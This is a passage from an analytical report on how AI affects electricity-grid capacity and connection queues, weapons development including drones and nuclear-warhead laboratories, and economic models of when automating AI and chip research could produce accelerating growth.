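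Grid operators can get more capacity from existing lines by rating them for actual weather conditions. The current a line can carry is limited by its temperature, which settles where the heating, I²R (current squared times resistance), equals the cooling from wind and air. Operators have traditionally assumed a hot day with little wind. If the real cooling is 40 per cent stronger than assumed, the line can safely carry 18 per cent more current, since √1.4 is about 1.18. PPL, a utility in Pennsylvania, began using sensors in 2022 to set ratings from actual conditions, and reported average capacity gains of almost 20 per cent and much lower congestion costs on those lines. Falling gas prices probably also reduced these costs. The Department of Energy estimates that congestion cost $21 billion nationwide in 2022 and $11 billion in 2023, and attributes the high 2022 figure to gas prices and storms.

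Operators calculate a power line's rating, the amount of power it can safely carry, mostly from sensor readings and a heat equation. AI forecasts the next day's rating, which operators need when they decide which plants to start. A wrong forecast is dangerous only if it is too high, so operators subtract a safety margin, which they can reduce when the model is more accurate.

AI probably adds least to dispatch, the minute-by-minute choice of plant outputs, because current software already finishes in time. A solver ten times faster could check more possible failures or include voltages properly, which would trim costs. Most congestion costs arise in only 5 per cent of hours, so most of the savings would come in those hours.

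### Studying connection requests

Before a power plant, a battery or a large data centre can be connected, engineers must study how it would affect the grid. Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of such projects are stuck in queues, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*.

The best-known attempt to speed this up with AI is at PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in the eastern United States. PJM (2025) announced a partnership with Google and Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Their first tool, HyperQ, reads applications and flags missing or inconsistent documents. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog*, an article that Google paid for, reports that some applications run to 6,000 pages and that HyperQ does in minutes checks that used to take weeks. The checks include whether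 the developer controls the land and has signed certain pages in ink.

In August 2026, 14 weeks after applications closed, PJM accepted 715 projects, with 201.5 GW of capacity, into the first round of a new process. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) confirms that staff are using HyperQ but says that PJM will evaluate its impact during the round, so there is no measured result yet. Developers presumably spent part of the 14 weeks correcting mistakes, and reading applications faster would not shorten that work.

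PJM's new rules probably did more than the software to make the queue manageable. According to Power Magazine, PJM used to study projects in the order they arrived, which let speculative ones pile up and delay the rest. Developers must now pay substantial deposits and prove they control a site.

HyperQ checks documents but does not do the electrical studies. MISO, the grid operator for much of the American Midwest, has tested software that does them, SUGAR from Pearl Street Technologies. In 2025 MISO reported that SUGAR had reproduced in ten days a first-phase study that had taken nearly two years by hand. This is the most impressive speed-up in the sector, but much of those two years was spent preparing data and waiting for staff. SUGAR's speed also comes mostly from better numerical methods and automation, with little machine learning.

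Large customers need similar studies, usually from their local utility. The results depend on the few hours a year when demand is highest, so a data centre that agrees to cut back in those hours may need fewer upgrades. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, software from the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 GPUs by 25 per cent for three hours by slowing or postponing less urgent work. Large clusters now contain hundreds of thousands of chips, and operators will want to see the software work at that scale before they rely on it.

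### One request from application to operation

A developer who applied to PJM to connect a solar farm at the end of 2020 would have received the main study results in June 2026. According to PJM's *Transition Cycle 2, Phase II System Impact Study Results* (2026), engineers simulated power flows at the summer peak, the winter peak and times of low demand. They also checked short circuits and, where needed, whether the grid would stay stable in the seconds after a fault.

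The computing for these steps takes less than five years. The application spent most of the five years waiting behind others while PJM changed its rules. PJM expects to finish this group's agreements in early 2027. It designed the new process to take one to two years.

Withdrawals cause further delay. Suppose five projects share a $100 million upgrade, so each owes $20 million. If two drop out, the others owe about $33 million each, and one of them may then leave as well. Engineers have to repeat the study each time, because the remaining projects may need different upgrades. Of the 533 projects that started in this group, 255 had withdrawn by June 2026, according to *PJM's Queue "Progress" Is Actually a 25 GW Indictment* by GridLab, an American organization that advises on grid policy. AI could help a lot here. If each new study took days, developers could learn early what they would owe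 and hopeless projects would leave sooner, though developers would still need time to raise the money.

After the study, the developer signs an agreement and pays for its share of the upgrades. Regulators are starting to make large customers pay similar costs. A headline in Utility Dive's *Trendline on Transmission* reports an order for the utility Dominion to charge data centres directly for some transmission costs.

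Projects then need permits, equipment and construction. PJM notes that timing now depends on permitting, supply chains and financing, all outside its control. In 2025, buyers of large transformers in the United States typically waited more than two years. Gas plants also have to wait for turbines, which are in limited supply (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026, *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*). Gas makes up about half of the capacity in PJM's new round.

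The table gives invented but plausible times for a solar farm under the new process. The middle column shows the times if AI makes the application check and the studies three times faster.

| Step | Without AI (months) | With AI (months) | Instant checks and studies (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application check | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Grid studies | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| Agreement and payment | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Permits, equipment and construction | 36 | 36 | 36 |
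| Final tests and connection | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 63 | 49 | 42 |
| Speed-up | 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Saving 14 months is worthwhile, and it could matter more than the table shows if long waits make projects fail. Prices, interest rates and subsidies can all change in five years, so a solar farm that made sense in 2020 may not in 2026. But a developer can apply for permits during the studies, in which case shorter studies save less time.

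PJM's figures suggest that studies are no longer its tightest bottleneck. It has 51 GW of projects with signed agreements, but says many are not being built or are delayed by problems such as state permits and scarce equipment. It connected only about 2.1 GW in 2025, according to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM awards interconnection agreements to 23 BESS resources*. At that pace, connecting all 51 GW would take about 24 years.

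### Planning new lines

Planners try to choose transmission lines that will still be useful decades from now. Thirty candidate lines can be combined in about a billion ways. Wind, sunshine and demand may also differ in each of the roughly 175,000 hours in 20 years. Planners normally simulate a few sample days for a few combinations, but a surrogate model lets them screen many more combinations.

Chile is replacing coal plants with wind and solar farms, and its planners use Tapestry's planning tool to model every hour of the next 20 years, Latitude Media reports. The results help developers decide where to put batteries. The article gives no figures for money saved or lines built sooner. A better plan may be worth more than a quicker one here, since a power line lasts a long time even if it is badly placed.

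Speed at this stage has limited value because so much work follows. The developers of SunZia, a line that carries wind power from New Mexico towards California, began work in 2006 and started construction in 2023. They spent most of that time on permits, land and disputes about the route. If AI had cut a year of planning to a month, the line would still have taken more than 16 years to reach construction. Hale (2025) reports in *1-year delay for large US grid projects can increase costs* that a one-year delay can raise the cost of a large American grid project by up to 37 per cent.

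Changing the law could save much more time than using AI. New American permitting reforms could cut years from transmission line development, according to Canary Media's *The US is bad at building big power lines. That might change*. AI can draft environmental reviews and sort public comments, but landowners and courts will still want time to consider them. China's lead in transmission owes far more to state control than to software. Its central government approves long lines and state-owned companies build them, often within two or three years of approval.

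### The Energy Department's targets

The US Department of Energy has made the grid one of 26 challenges in its Genesis Mission. The department's *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy* aims to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improve the cost and reliability of electricity by "at least 10%". The effort covers planning, connections, operations and security.

These are targets, and the document reports no results. It gives no deadline and doesn't identify the decisions or how long they take now. It also sets 10% as the minimum improvement for one target, but the department's announcement weakened this to "up to 10%", as quoted in Control Design's *Energy Department announces 26 Genesis Mission science and technology challenges*.

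A 100-fold speed-up of a study is believable, since MISO's test came close to that. But based on the table above, making both the application check and the studies 100 times faster would shorten the whole wait from 63 months to 42, a 1.5-fold speed-up.

The target of cutting electricity costs by 10 per cent looks harder to meet. Americans pay roughly $500 billion a year for electricity, so a 10 per cent cut would save about $50 billion. Removing all grid congestion in 2023 would have saved about $11 billion, or 2 per cent. The rest would have to come from sources such as cheaper construction, less spare capacity and fewer breakdowns. AI could contribute to each, but the document does not explain how the savings would add up to 10 per cent.

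*Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the American think tank IFP, says the challenge builds largely on modelling that a national laboratory in Colorado was already doing. That makes useful tools more likely, but it will also make it hard to tell how much the programme added. The department acknowledges that utilities have little tolerance for risk. They have good reason to be cautious, because they get far more blame for a blackout than credit for making the grid slightly cheaper.

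### How much power AI could add

AI has probably added very little new generating capacity so far. PJM does not expect to complete the first round that uses HyperQ until 2028, so the tool can't yet have brought a new power plant into service. Forecasts and better line ratings have made existing plants and lines more useful, but nobody appears to have published a national total of these gains in gigawatts.

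Faster studies would bring a one-time gain in connected capacity. Suppose a region connects 10 GW a year and AI brings every project forward by 14 months. The region would eventually have about 12 GW more connected at any given time than it would have had without AI, but it would still connect only 10 GW a year. To raise that rate, it would need more transformers, turbines and electricians. Even the one-time gain requires suppliers to deliver some equipment early.

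Using the existing grid more fully could add much more. The IEA estimates that technology such as better line ratings, together with more flexible connection rules, could make room for up to 1,600 GW of the projects now waiting to connect worldwide. AI would be responsible for only part of that. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated that existing US power systems could serve 76 GW of new demand if those customers accepted cuts equal to about 22 hours of full shutdown a year. That demand could use up to 660 TWh a year, more than three times what American data centres used in 2023.

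The Duke estimate is an upper limit, because it ignores transmission bottlenecks and assumes that existing plants can run more often. It also depends more on contracts than on AI, because a data centre could meet most of its obligation to draw less grid power by using backup generators or switching off. AI makes these contracts easier to accept by choosing which computing jobs to delay and predicting a day ahead when the cuts will come.

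Extra power of this kind would help AI developers most in the United States, where PJM's latest auction for future capacity secured 6.8 GW less than the grid operator needs for reliable supply in 2028 and 2029. In China, where data centres use about 1 per cent of the country's electricity and advanced chips are scarcer than power, most of the benefit would go to factories.

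## Weapons development

The time needed to change or replace a weapon ranges from weeks to decades. Ukrainian engineers can rewrite a drone's software in days and test the new version in the next battle. A major American missile or aircraft usually takes more than ten years to reach service. Changes to nuclear warheads take about as long, and the United States has not conducted an explosive nuclear test since 1992. AI can speed up the programming and calculation for all these weapons, but engineers still have to find out whether the weapons work.

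| Type of weapon | Typical development cycle | Where AI helps most | Where it helps least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones and electronic warfare | Weeks to months | Software updates, image recognition, analysis of combat footage | Supply of parts, training of pilots |
| Missiles, aircraft and ships | 11 to 12 years | Simulation, software, choice of tests | Immature technology, trials, contracts, factories |
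| Nuclear warheads | A decade or more | Simulation, old records, materials research, paperwork | Scarce experiments, ageing tests, production |

### Drones and electronic warfare

In Ukraine, both sides steer most small drones by radio and try to jam each other's signals. When jamming starts to bring down a drone, its makers change the radio or the software, and the enemy looks for a way to jam the new version. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that a radio in Ukraine lasted about three months before troops had to reprogram or replace it. He said a new weapon worked at its best for about two weeks before countermeasures appeared. His example was a satellite-guided American artillery shell, whose success rate fell from 70 per cent to 6 per cent in six weeks.

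Suppose the enemy needs six weeks to counter each new version of a drone, and the makers then need six weeks to get it working again. The drone is effective half the time. If AI cuts the makers' time to three weeks, the drone is effective two-thirds of the time. But if the enemy also uses AI and finds each countermeasure in three weeks, the share falls back to half, and neither side has gained anything from going through the cycle twice as fast.

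The best public figures on AI in Ukraine's drone war are for software that lets a drone recognise a target and keep flying towards it after jamming has cut the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in 2025 that this software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. But only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were equipped with AI. At the midpoints of Bondar's ranges, those 10,000 would have made 7,500 hits and the others nearly 300,000, which puts the AI drones' share at about 2.5 per cent of all hits. AI drones were still uncommon in 2025, when the American company Auterion agreed to supply 33,000 guidance kits and Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million drones.

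Most of the speed comes from cheap hardware and constant combat. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, credits Ukraine with transforming the use of cheap, disposable drones, with help from commercial systems such as Starlink satellite internet. A small attack drone costs a few hundred dollars, so its makers can afford to lose many while they learn what works. Since 2025, Ukrainian units have also earned points for hits confirmed on video. They can spend the points on the drones they prefer, so manufacturers quickly learn which models work. One of the most effective answers to jamming needs no AI. Russian and then Ukrainian forces began steering drones through a thin optical cable that unwinds behind them, which radio jamming can't affect.

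Engineers can also use AI to develop drones. Coding agents can write and test software updates, and image-recognition models can learn from combat footage. Reuters reported in 2024 that one Ukrainian organisation had collected two million hours of drone video. Nobody appears to have published how many days AI saves on a typical update. AI can't be the main reason for the short cycles Patt described, because those cycles predate capable coding agents. AI also can't supply motors and batteries, many of which come from China.

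### Missiles, aircraft and ships

*Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) has the latest figures on how long major American weapons take to develop. The report is by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, and covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, which will cost more than $2.4 trillion in total. The 43 major programmes already in service took an average of 11 years from their start to initial capability, the point at which the first units can use and maintain the weapon. Another 17 are expected to take just over 12 years. GAO thinks the average will rise because several programmes have postponed important tests without changing their delivery dates.

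The delays come from immature technology, faulty software and poor test results, among other causes. The Pentagon has a faster route meant to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology. The F-15EX fighter, which used mature technology, reached full production within five years. Some programmes never deliver. In late 2025 an Air Force official recommended cancelling a control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years and $7 billion. In a separate audit, GAO found that the Army still had no operational version of an augmented-reality headset after three attempts in eight years.

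AI would speed up only part of a weapons programme. Suppose design and simulation take 30 per cent of an 11-year programme, and AI makes them three times faster. The whole programme would then take 8.8 years, or 1.25 times faster. Waiting for a key technology to mature before starting might take three years off the official total, but part of that time would be spent waiting before the programme began.

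Software development is easier to speed up. In 2022 and 2023, teams working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had AI programs fly a modified F-16 that was about 30 years old. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight software over 21 test flights, and within a year the AI-controlled jet was flying mock dogfights against a human pilot. Updating the software of existing weapons may therefore be AI's largest near-term contribution to weapons development, since it avoids most of the 11 years.

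Experience with earlier design software gives reason for caution. Boeing and the Swedish company Saab designed the T-7A training jet largely on computers and flew it about three years after they started. The Air Force planned to have it ready for use in 2024, but problems with the ejection system and flight software have delayed it by at least three years.

Many programmes also lack the data and staff to use AI well. GAO found that few had built a full digital twin, a computer model that receives live data from the physical weapon. Most reported staffing problems and had not replaced people who left. AI could do some of the missing staff's paperwork, but experienced engineers still have to judge whether a design is safe.

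The government nevertheless has ambitious targets. In July 2026 it expanded the Genesis Mission from 26 challenges to 33, according to GovCIO's *More agencies join Genesis Mission to further AI enabled research* (2026). The revised list, in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, includes a plan to cut the time it takes to develop weapon components and systems "from years to months". The plan covers conventional and nuclear weapons and includes certification, the formal decision that a design meets its requirements.

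A timeline of months may be realistic for a single component, but it is much harder to believe for a whole aircraft, which has to pass flight tests and go into production. The Department of Energy itself identifies large metal castings and forgings as a key bottleneck. AI can help engineers design these parts and predict defects, but foundries also need furnaces, presses and skilled workers.

### Nuclear warheads and the case for speed

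American warhead designers have had to work without full nuclear tests for more than 30 years. Underground explosions used to provide data on matter at extreme temperatures and pressures, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025), one of the country's three main weapons laboratories. Designers now get this data from laser experiments and computer models. The United States signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996 but has never ratified it, so the halt is a policy that a president could reverse.

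Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade, according to *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025). Small problems can cause long delays. In 2019 officials disclosed that a commercial electronic part costing about $5 might not last the decades a warhead stays in service. Replacing it delayed two programmes by about a year and a half. AI might have flagged the part earlier, but engineers would still have had to test the replacement.

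Generous and colleagues, who work with the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argue that this pace is becoming dangerous. Military planners assume that science moves slowly enough for a weapon to stay useful for decades. If AI makes science much faster, a rival might learn how to defeat a weapon before its owner can modify it.

*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives a hypothetical example in which AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, and navies might be able to find submarines that the United States is only now building. The tenfold speed-up is an assumption rather than a forecast, and undersea research also needs trials at sea, which AI can't make ten times shorter.

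The Los Alamos paper also argues that AI makes it affordable to test ideas that are unlikely to work. A team of experts might spend a million dollars on one promising idea in cryptography, while AI could generate and test a thousand for a few hundred dollars. At those prices, AI is worth trying even if each of its ideas is a million times less likely to work than the experts' idea. But the argument applies only where checking is cheap, as Generous and colleagues acknowledge. If each idea needed a $100,000 experiment, checking a thousand would cost $100 million. Much of the work on warheads is closer to the second case.

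### AI at the weapons laboratories

The weapons laboratories already use AI widely. An official from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear stockpile, told a Senate committee that AI was helping to maintain and modernise every current warhead (Washington Times, 2025). Los Alamos runs OpenAI models on a classified supercomputer that it uses to study how plutonium ages, according to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer*. Sandia Lab News (2026) lists newly funded AI projects for nuclear security, including one on ceramics.

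These sources give no figures for the time saved. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *ASC Newsletter* reports that computing specialists at Sandia worked with the team for a future submarine warhead and cut the time for modelling the whole system from six months to six weeks. This is one of the few published speed-ups, and it may not involve AI.

The original 26 challenges are the fullest public account of what the laboratories want from AI. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven on nuclear weapons and national security. The table summarises those seven, using the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*.

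| Subject | Planned use of AI | Promised gain |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency response | Combine sensor data, simulations and intelligence | Response within hours, not days |
| Historic data | Digitise eight decades of tests and research | About a tenth of the manual cataloguing |
| Research facilities | Plan experiments and adjust them as they run | More experiments, fewer costly physical tests |
| Design and production | Connect models of weapons with models of factories | New weapons in "a fraction" of the usual time |
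| Proliferation | Search satellite images and other data for suspicious activity | Warnings in near real time |
| Safety rules | Draft safety analyses and work plans | Planning and paperwork time cut by more than half |
| Nuclear forensics | Trace radioactive material to its source | An end to delays of several days |

Three of these subjects (emergency response, proliferation and forensics) are mainly about protecting people from nuclear threats. The other four are about maintaining, designing and producing American weapons. The seven do not include a challenge elsewhere in the list on materials for "strategic deterrence".

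Digitising old records looks the most achievable, because AI does this well and people can check each result against the original page. It could also be valuable to the United States, which carried out 1,054 nuclear tests to China's 45, so its laboratories have far more data for training and checking their models. But this data advantage can't grow while neither country tests.

AI could realistically reduce paperwork too, although a mistake in a safety analysis for a plutonium plant could be disastrous. Production may be the biggest constraint. Congress required the Department of Energy to be able to make at least 80 plutonium cores a year by 2030, and officials have said they will miss that date.

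The NNSA's first finished product from the Genesis Mission is Aires Tide, a vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a warhead would experience in flight. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* reports that researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months. That would normally take about two years, so the work was nearly five times faster. NNSA (2026) claims the project was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than traditional manufacturing. Neither announcement explains why the speed figures differ.

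Much of the gain probably came from 3D printing, which produced the whole outer structure in less than six days. Nobody built a comparison vehicle with 3D printing but without AI. Aires Tide is also a demonstrator that will not go into production, so it did not have to meet the standards for a real warhead. It could still be useful, because cheaper test vehicles would let the laboratories run more flight tests, and a shortage of physical tests is one of their main constraints.

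### Fusion experiments

Fusion research offers a rare public example of an AI prediction that researchers could check against a physical result. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, lasers compress a small pellet of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fuse. In December 2022, an experiment there became the first to achieve ignition, which here means releasing more energy than the lasers delivered. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules, and the experiment released 3.15.

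*Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (2025) describes a model that gave ignition a probability of more than 70 per cent before the experiment. The model combined simulations, deep learning, earlier experimental data and Bayesian statistics. In general, methods of this kind begin with many simulations and a surrogate model trained on them. Researchers then use earlier experiments to estimate conditions that they can't measure directly, such as small flaws in the fuel pellet. If z stands for those conditions, Bayes' rule gives

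p(z | data) ∝ p(data | z) p(z).

Values of z that would have produced the earlier results become more probable. The researchers draw many values of z from this updated distribution and run each through the surrogate for the new experiment. The share of runs that reach ignition is the predicted probability of ignition.

The model made this prediction in advance, but one success is weak evidence that the model is accurate. Ignition was only about 1.4 times as likely under a 70 per cent forecast as under a coin toss. The model also predicted an experiment's result, which is easier than designing a better experiment.

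AI is taking on more of the design work. Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design* describes semi-autonomous AI systems that work alongside Livermore's designers. Machine learning has also helped researchers find a design whose simulated output is more than ten times that of a 2021 experiment.

The largest measured improvement came mainly from better hardware. In April 2025 the facility produced a record 8.6 megajoules, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). An earlier test of the same target design had produced 5 megajoules. The laboratory attributes the 72 per cent increase to a higher-quality target and better laser delivery.

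Experiments are also scarce. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) reports that laser facilities typically allow five to ten shots a day, on a few days a year. A team with three days would get 15 to 30 shots. AI can make each shot more informative, but the equipment wears out. Brunton's *National Ignition Facility Update* (2026) reports that growing damage to the facility's optics had forced a temporary limit on laser energy.

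### Trusting models without a full test

Unlike fusion researchers, who can run another experiment if a model is wrong, warhead designers can't run a full test, so they need other reasons to trust their models. If a surrogate model differs from the simulation it imitates, engineers can detect the error by running the simulation again. But the simulation can also be wrong about the real weapon, and more computing won't reveal that error if every program relies on the same mistaken physics.

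This problem is older than AI. The laboratories have relied on simulations since the 1990s and check them against old test data and experiments on parts of the problem. AI could reduce the risk by finding contradictions in the old records or choosing more informative experiments. It could also increase the risk by making new designs easier to produce, since learned models are least reliable for designs that differ a lot from anything the country has tested. If the laboratories produced many such designs, officials might come under pressure to resume explosive testing. Renewed testing could help China more than the United States, because China has less test data and so more to learn.

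The Department of Energy asks for models that indicate how uncertain their results are, records of how each result was reached, and human approval of important decisions. The revised list keeps weapon professionals responsible for technical judgements with serious consequences. But human approval is a weak safeguard if people mostly accept what AI suggests, as the data analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment usually did.

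Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, considers AI the next step in a long history of computing at the weapons laboratories. Lin worries most that many people treat it as an oracle that can tell them the truth, Scientific American reports. He thinks this is especially dangerous when officials are judging whether an attack is under way.

### Chinese military research

Less is known about China, because it publishes no equivalent of GAO's audits. Generous and colleagues describe China's AI companies and its armed forces as tightly integrated. Contract records support part of this. In 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices from the Chinese military, published in 2023 and 2024. More than 1,500 organisations had won contracts, including many private companies and universities. The notices show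 broad demand for AI, but not whether the products worked or whether any weapon arrived sooner.

Chinese researchers have claimed large gains in speed. The South China Morning Post reported in 2023 that a naval design institute had used AI to lay out a warship's electrical systems in a day, a job that would take people nearly a year. In 2025 Reuters described a university team that said its system, based on the Chinese model DeepSeek, could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. No outsiders have tested either claim. Both concern single tasks, and laying out a ship's electrical systems is a small part of the years of work needed to design and build it.

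An earlier CSET study of articles by Chinese military experts found that they worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and AI systems that commanders could not trust. American officials face much the same problems.

There is no good public evidence on whether AI has sped up Chinese warhead research. The Pentagon estimates that China had a little over 600 warheads in 2024 and will have more than 1,000 by 2030, but a growing stockpile mainly reflects production. Satellite images have shown a large laser fusion centre under construction in Mianyang. Decker Eveleth of CNA, an American research organisation, estimated that its experiment bay would be about 50 per cent bigger than Livermore's. If the centre works, Chinese scientists will be able to check their models against the kind of data that American scientists already have.

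### What weapons research gives back

Weapons research has helped the chip industry before. In 1962 the US government bought every integrated circuit that American companies made, largely for missiles and spacecraft. By 1968 it bought 37 per cent, and the average price had fallen from $50 to just over $2. Bego points out that semiconductors, GPS and the internet all grew partly out of Cold War military contracts.

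The armed forces now account for perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of demand for ordinary chips, too little to do this again. Commercial investment in AI is also far larger than military investment. Bego cites an estimate that American and European defence start-ups raised $7.7 billion of venture capital in the first ten months of 2025. The largest American technology companies spent over $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure that year, about 40 times as much. Military money can still matter in smaller countries or specialised fields, where a few large orders may keep a company in business.

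Technology now often moves from civilian companies to the armed forces. Ukraine's drones grew out of hobby electronics, and Los Alamos uses models that OpenAI developed for the general public. Some still moves the other way. For example, software that guides a drone without a radio link could help inspect remote oil installations. But secrecy slows such spin-offs, and weapons projects also take engineers and computing power away from civilian research. At Livermore, weapons activities make up roughly 89 per cent of the budget request for 2027, according to Tri-Valley CAREs, a local group that campaigns against nuclear weapons.

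Spin-offs don't always stay in the country that paid for them. In the 1990s three American laboratories, including Livermore and Sandia, did much of the early research on EUV lithography, with money from Intel and other chipmakers. Yet only ASML, a Dutch company, now makes EUV machines. American companies still benefit by buying chips made with these machines, but so do many of their foreign competitors.

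Combat data may be harder for rivals to obtain. Ukraine's drone footage can train models to recognise vehicles in smoke or bad weather, which could improve civilian robots a little. But new countermeasures may make parts of the footage obsolete within a few months.

Weapons could affect AI far more by protecting or threatening supplies. Many countries rely on TSMC for AI development, which a navy could protect by keeping Taiwan's ports open or severely damage by closing them. Neither would speed up research, and a country that depended on Taiwanese chips would also hurt itself by blockading the island. Governments can also restrict supplies without fighting, as China has done by limiting exports of drone parts that Ukrainian manufacturers need.

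## How gains in one sector speed research in the others

Weapons research does little to advance AI, and a better grid helps AI only where data centres are short of power. The links between AI software and chips are much stronger. Some economists calculate that these links could make growth accelerate even if AI did only a fifth of chip research. That result depends mostly on a single estimate of how quickly chip research gets harder.

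### When self-improvement accelerates

The simplest model of self-improvement follows one quantity, A, the level of a technology. The technology helps to improve itself, so its rate of progress depends on its current level:

dA/dt = A^(1−β).

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(−β). If β is zero, the growth rate is constant, so the technology grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time.

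If β is above zero, the growth rate falls as the technology improves. With β at 1, a technology that starts at level 1 reaches 2 after one year and 3 after two, so its growth rate falls from 100 per cent in the first year to 50 per cent in the second. If β is below zero, the growth rate rises. With β at −1, the technology's level doubles in six months, doubles again in the next three months and again in the next six weeks, and reaches infinity at the end of the year.

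In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A model that predicts infinite growth can still describe a long stretch of growth before it fails. Human population is an example. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, starts with about 200 million people in the year 0. The population took roughly 1,100 years to double, and later doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people had more ideas about farming, which fed more people. This acceleration ended in the 1960s, when population growth began to slow.

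In most technologies β is above zero, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Progress continues because companies and governments keep adding researchers. If R is research effort, the model becomes

dA/dt = R × A^(1−β).

The growth rate is now R/A^β, which stays constant only if research effort grows β times as fast as the technology. AI can supply that effort. If AI did all the research, and the amount it could do rose in proportion to A, the growth rate would be proportional to A^(1−β). Growth would then accelerate for any β below 1, whereas without AI researchers it would accelerate only for β below zero.

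### How fast research gets harder

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured β in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They estimated research effort by dividing research spending by a skilled worker's wage, then divided each technology's growth rate by that effort to get research productivity. β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology grows.

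For chips, Bloom and co-authors used Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, which is about 35 per cent growth a year, compounded continuously. Research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year, so β is about 0.2. 80,000 Hours' figures, an 18-fold rise in investment for a millionfold rise in computing power, give nearly the same value.

Research productivity in the American economy as a whole has fallen by 5.1 per cent a year since the 1930s. Technology, measured as output for a given amount of labour and equipment, grew by a little over 1.6 per cent a year, which makes β about 3.1.

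Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the wider economy, but it fell far less for each doubling of technology, because chips progressed so much more over the same period. To keep up the pace after each doubling of transistor numbers, chipmakers needed about 15 per cent more research effort, whereas the country needed more than eight times its previous effort after each doubling of the economy's technology.

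Part of this difference comes from the choice of measure. Ord notes that chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the usual rating scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Counting transistors can likewise make progress in chips look faster. If a chip's usefulness rose only with the square root of its transistor count, β for chips would be 0.4.

AI software is newer and harder to measure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls to a third each year. They assume that AI research effort has also roughly tripled each year, which makes β about 1. They cite another estimate that efficiency rises tenfold each year, which would make β about 0.5.

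### The explosion condition

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine several feedback loops in one model. They call growth explosive if its rate keeps rising. Their condition for explosive growth is easiest to understand by following a small gain through the economy.

Suppose the amount of work AI can do rises by 1 per cent. That amount depends on the number of chips, the performance of each chip and the efficiency of the software. If AI does a share fS of software research, total effort in that field rises by about fS per cent. The software eventually becomes fS/βS per cent more efficient, where βS measures how quickly software research gets harder. Likewise, the performance of each chip eventually rises by fH/βH per cent, where fH and βH are the corresponding values for chip research.

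The extra AI also produces more goods and services, and some of the money from them buys more chips. AI does a share fY of the work in this final output, which adds fY per cent. AI's share fA of general research raises the productivity of the whole economy, which pays for more chips too. Growth is explosive if the original 1 per cent comes back as more than 1 per cent:

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1.

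Here 1 − α is labour's share of income, which the table assumes is 60 per cent. The table uses the paper's values of about 1 for βS, 0.2 for βH and 3.1 for βA.

| Work that AI does | Contribution if AI does all of it | Automation share that reaches 1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 1 | 100% |
| Software research | 1 | 100% |
| Chip research | 5 | 20% |
| General research | 0.54 | Impossible |

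If AI automated chip research alone, doing 20 per cent of it would be enough to reach the threshold. If AI automated equal shares of software and chip research, about 17 per cent of each would be enough, since 0.17 + 0.17/0.2 is 1.02, just above 1. Automating all four kinds of work equally lowers the required share only to about 13 per cent.

Automating chip research has the most weight because the formula divides its automation share by 0.2. One percentage point of automation in chip research counts as much as five points in software or about nine in general research. In the model, a country that fully automated general research but did not automate chip or software research would never reach the threshold.

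A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. If each 1 per cent gain leads to a further gain of half a per cent, which leads to another of a quarter, and so on, the total gain is 2 per cent. Progress could then run at about twice its old pace for as long as people kept adding researchers and money. If each further gain were 0.9 times the one before, the multiple would be ten.

#### Researchers who duplicate each other's work

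Researchers working at the same time often try the same ideas. Economists represent this with an exponent λ below 1, so doubling the number of researchers multiplies useful effort by only 2^λ. Accounting for this overlap multiplies each research term in the condition by λ. With λ at 0.5, AI would need to do 40 per cent of chip research, or a third of both software and chip research, to meet it.
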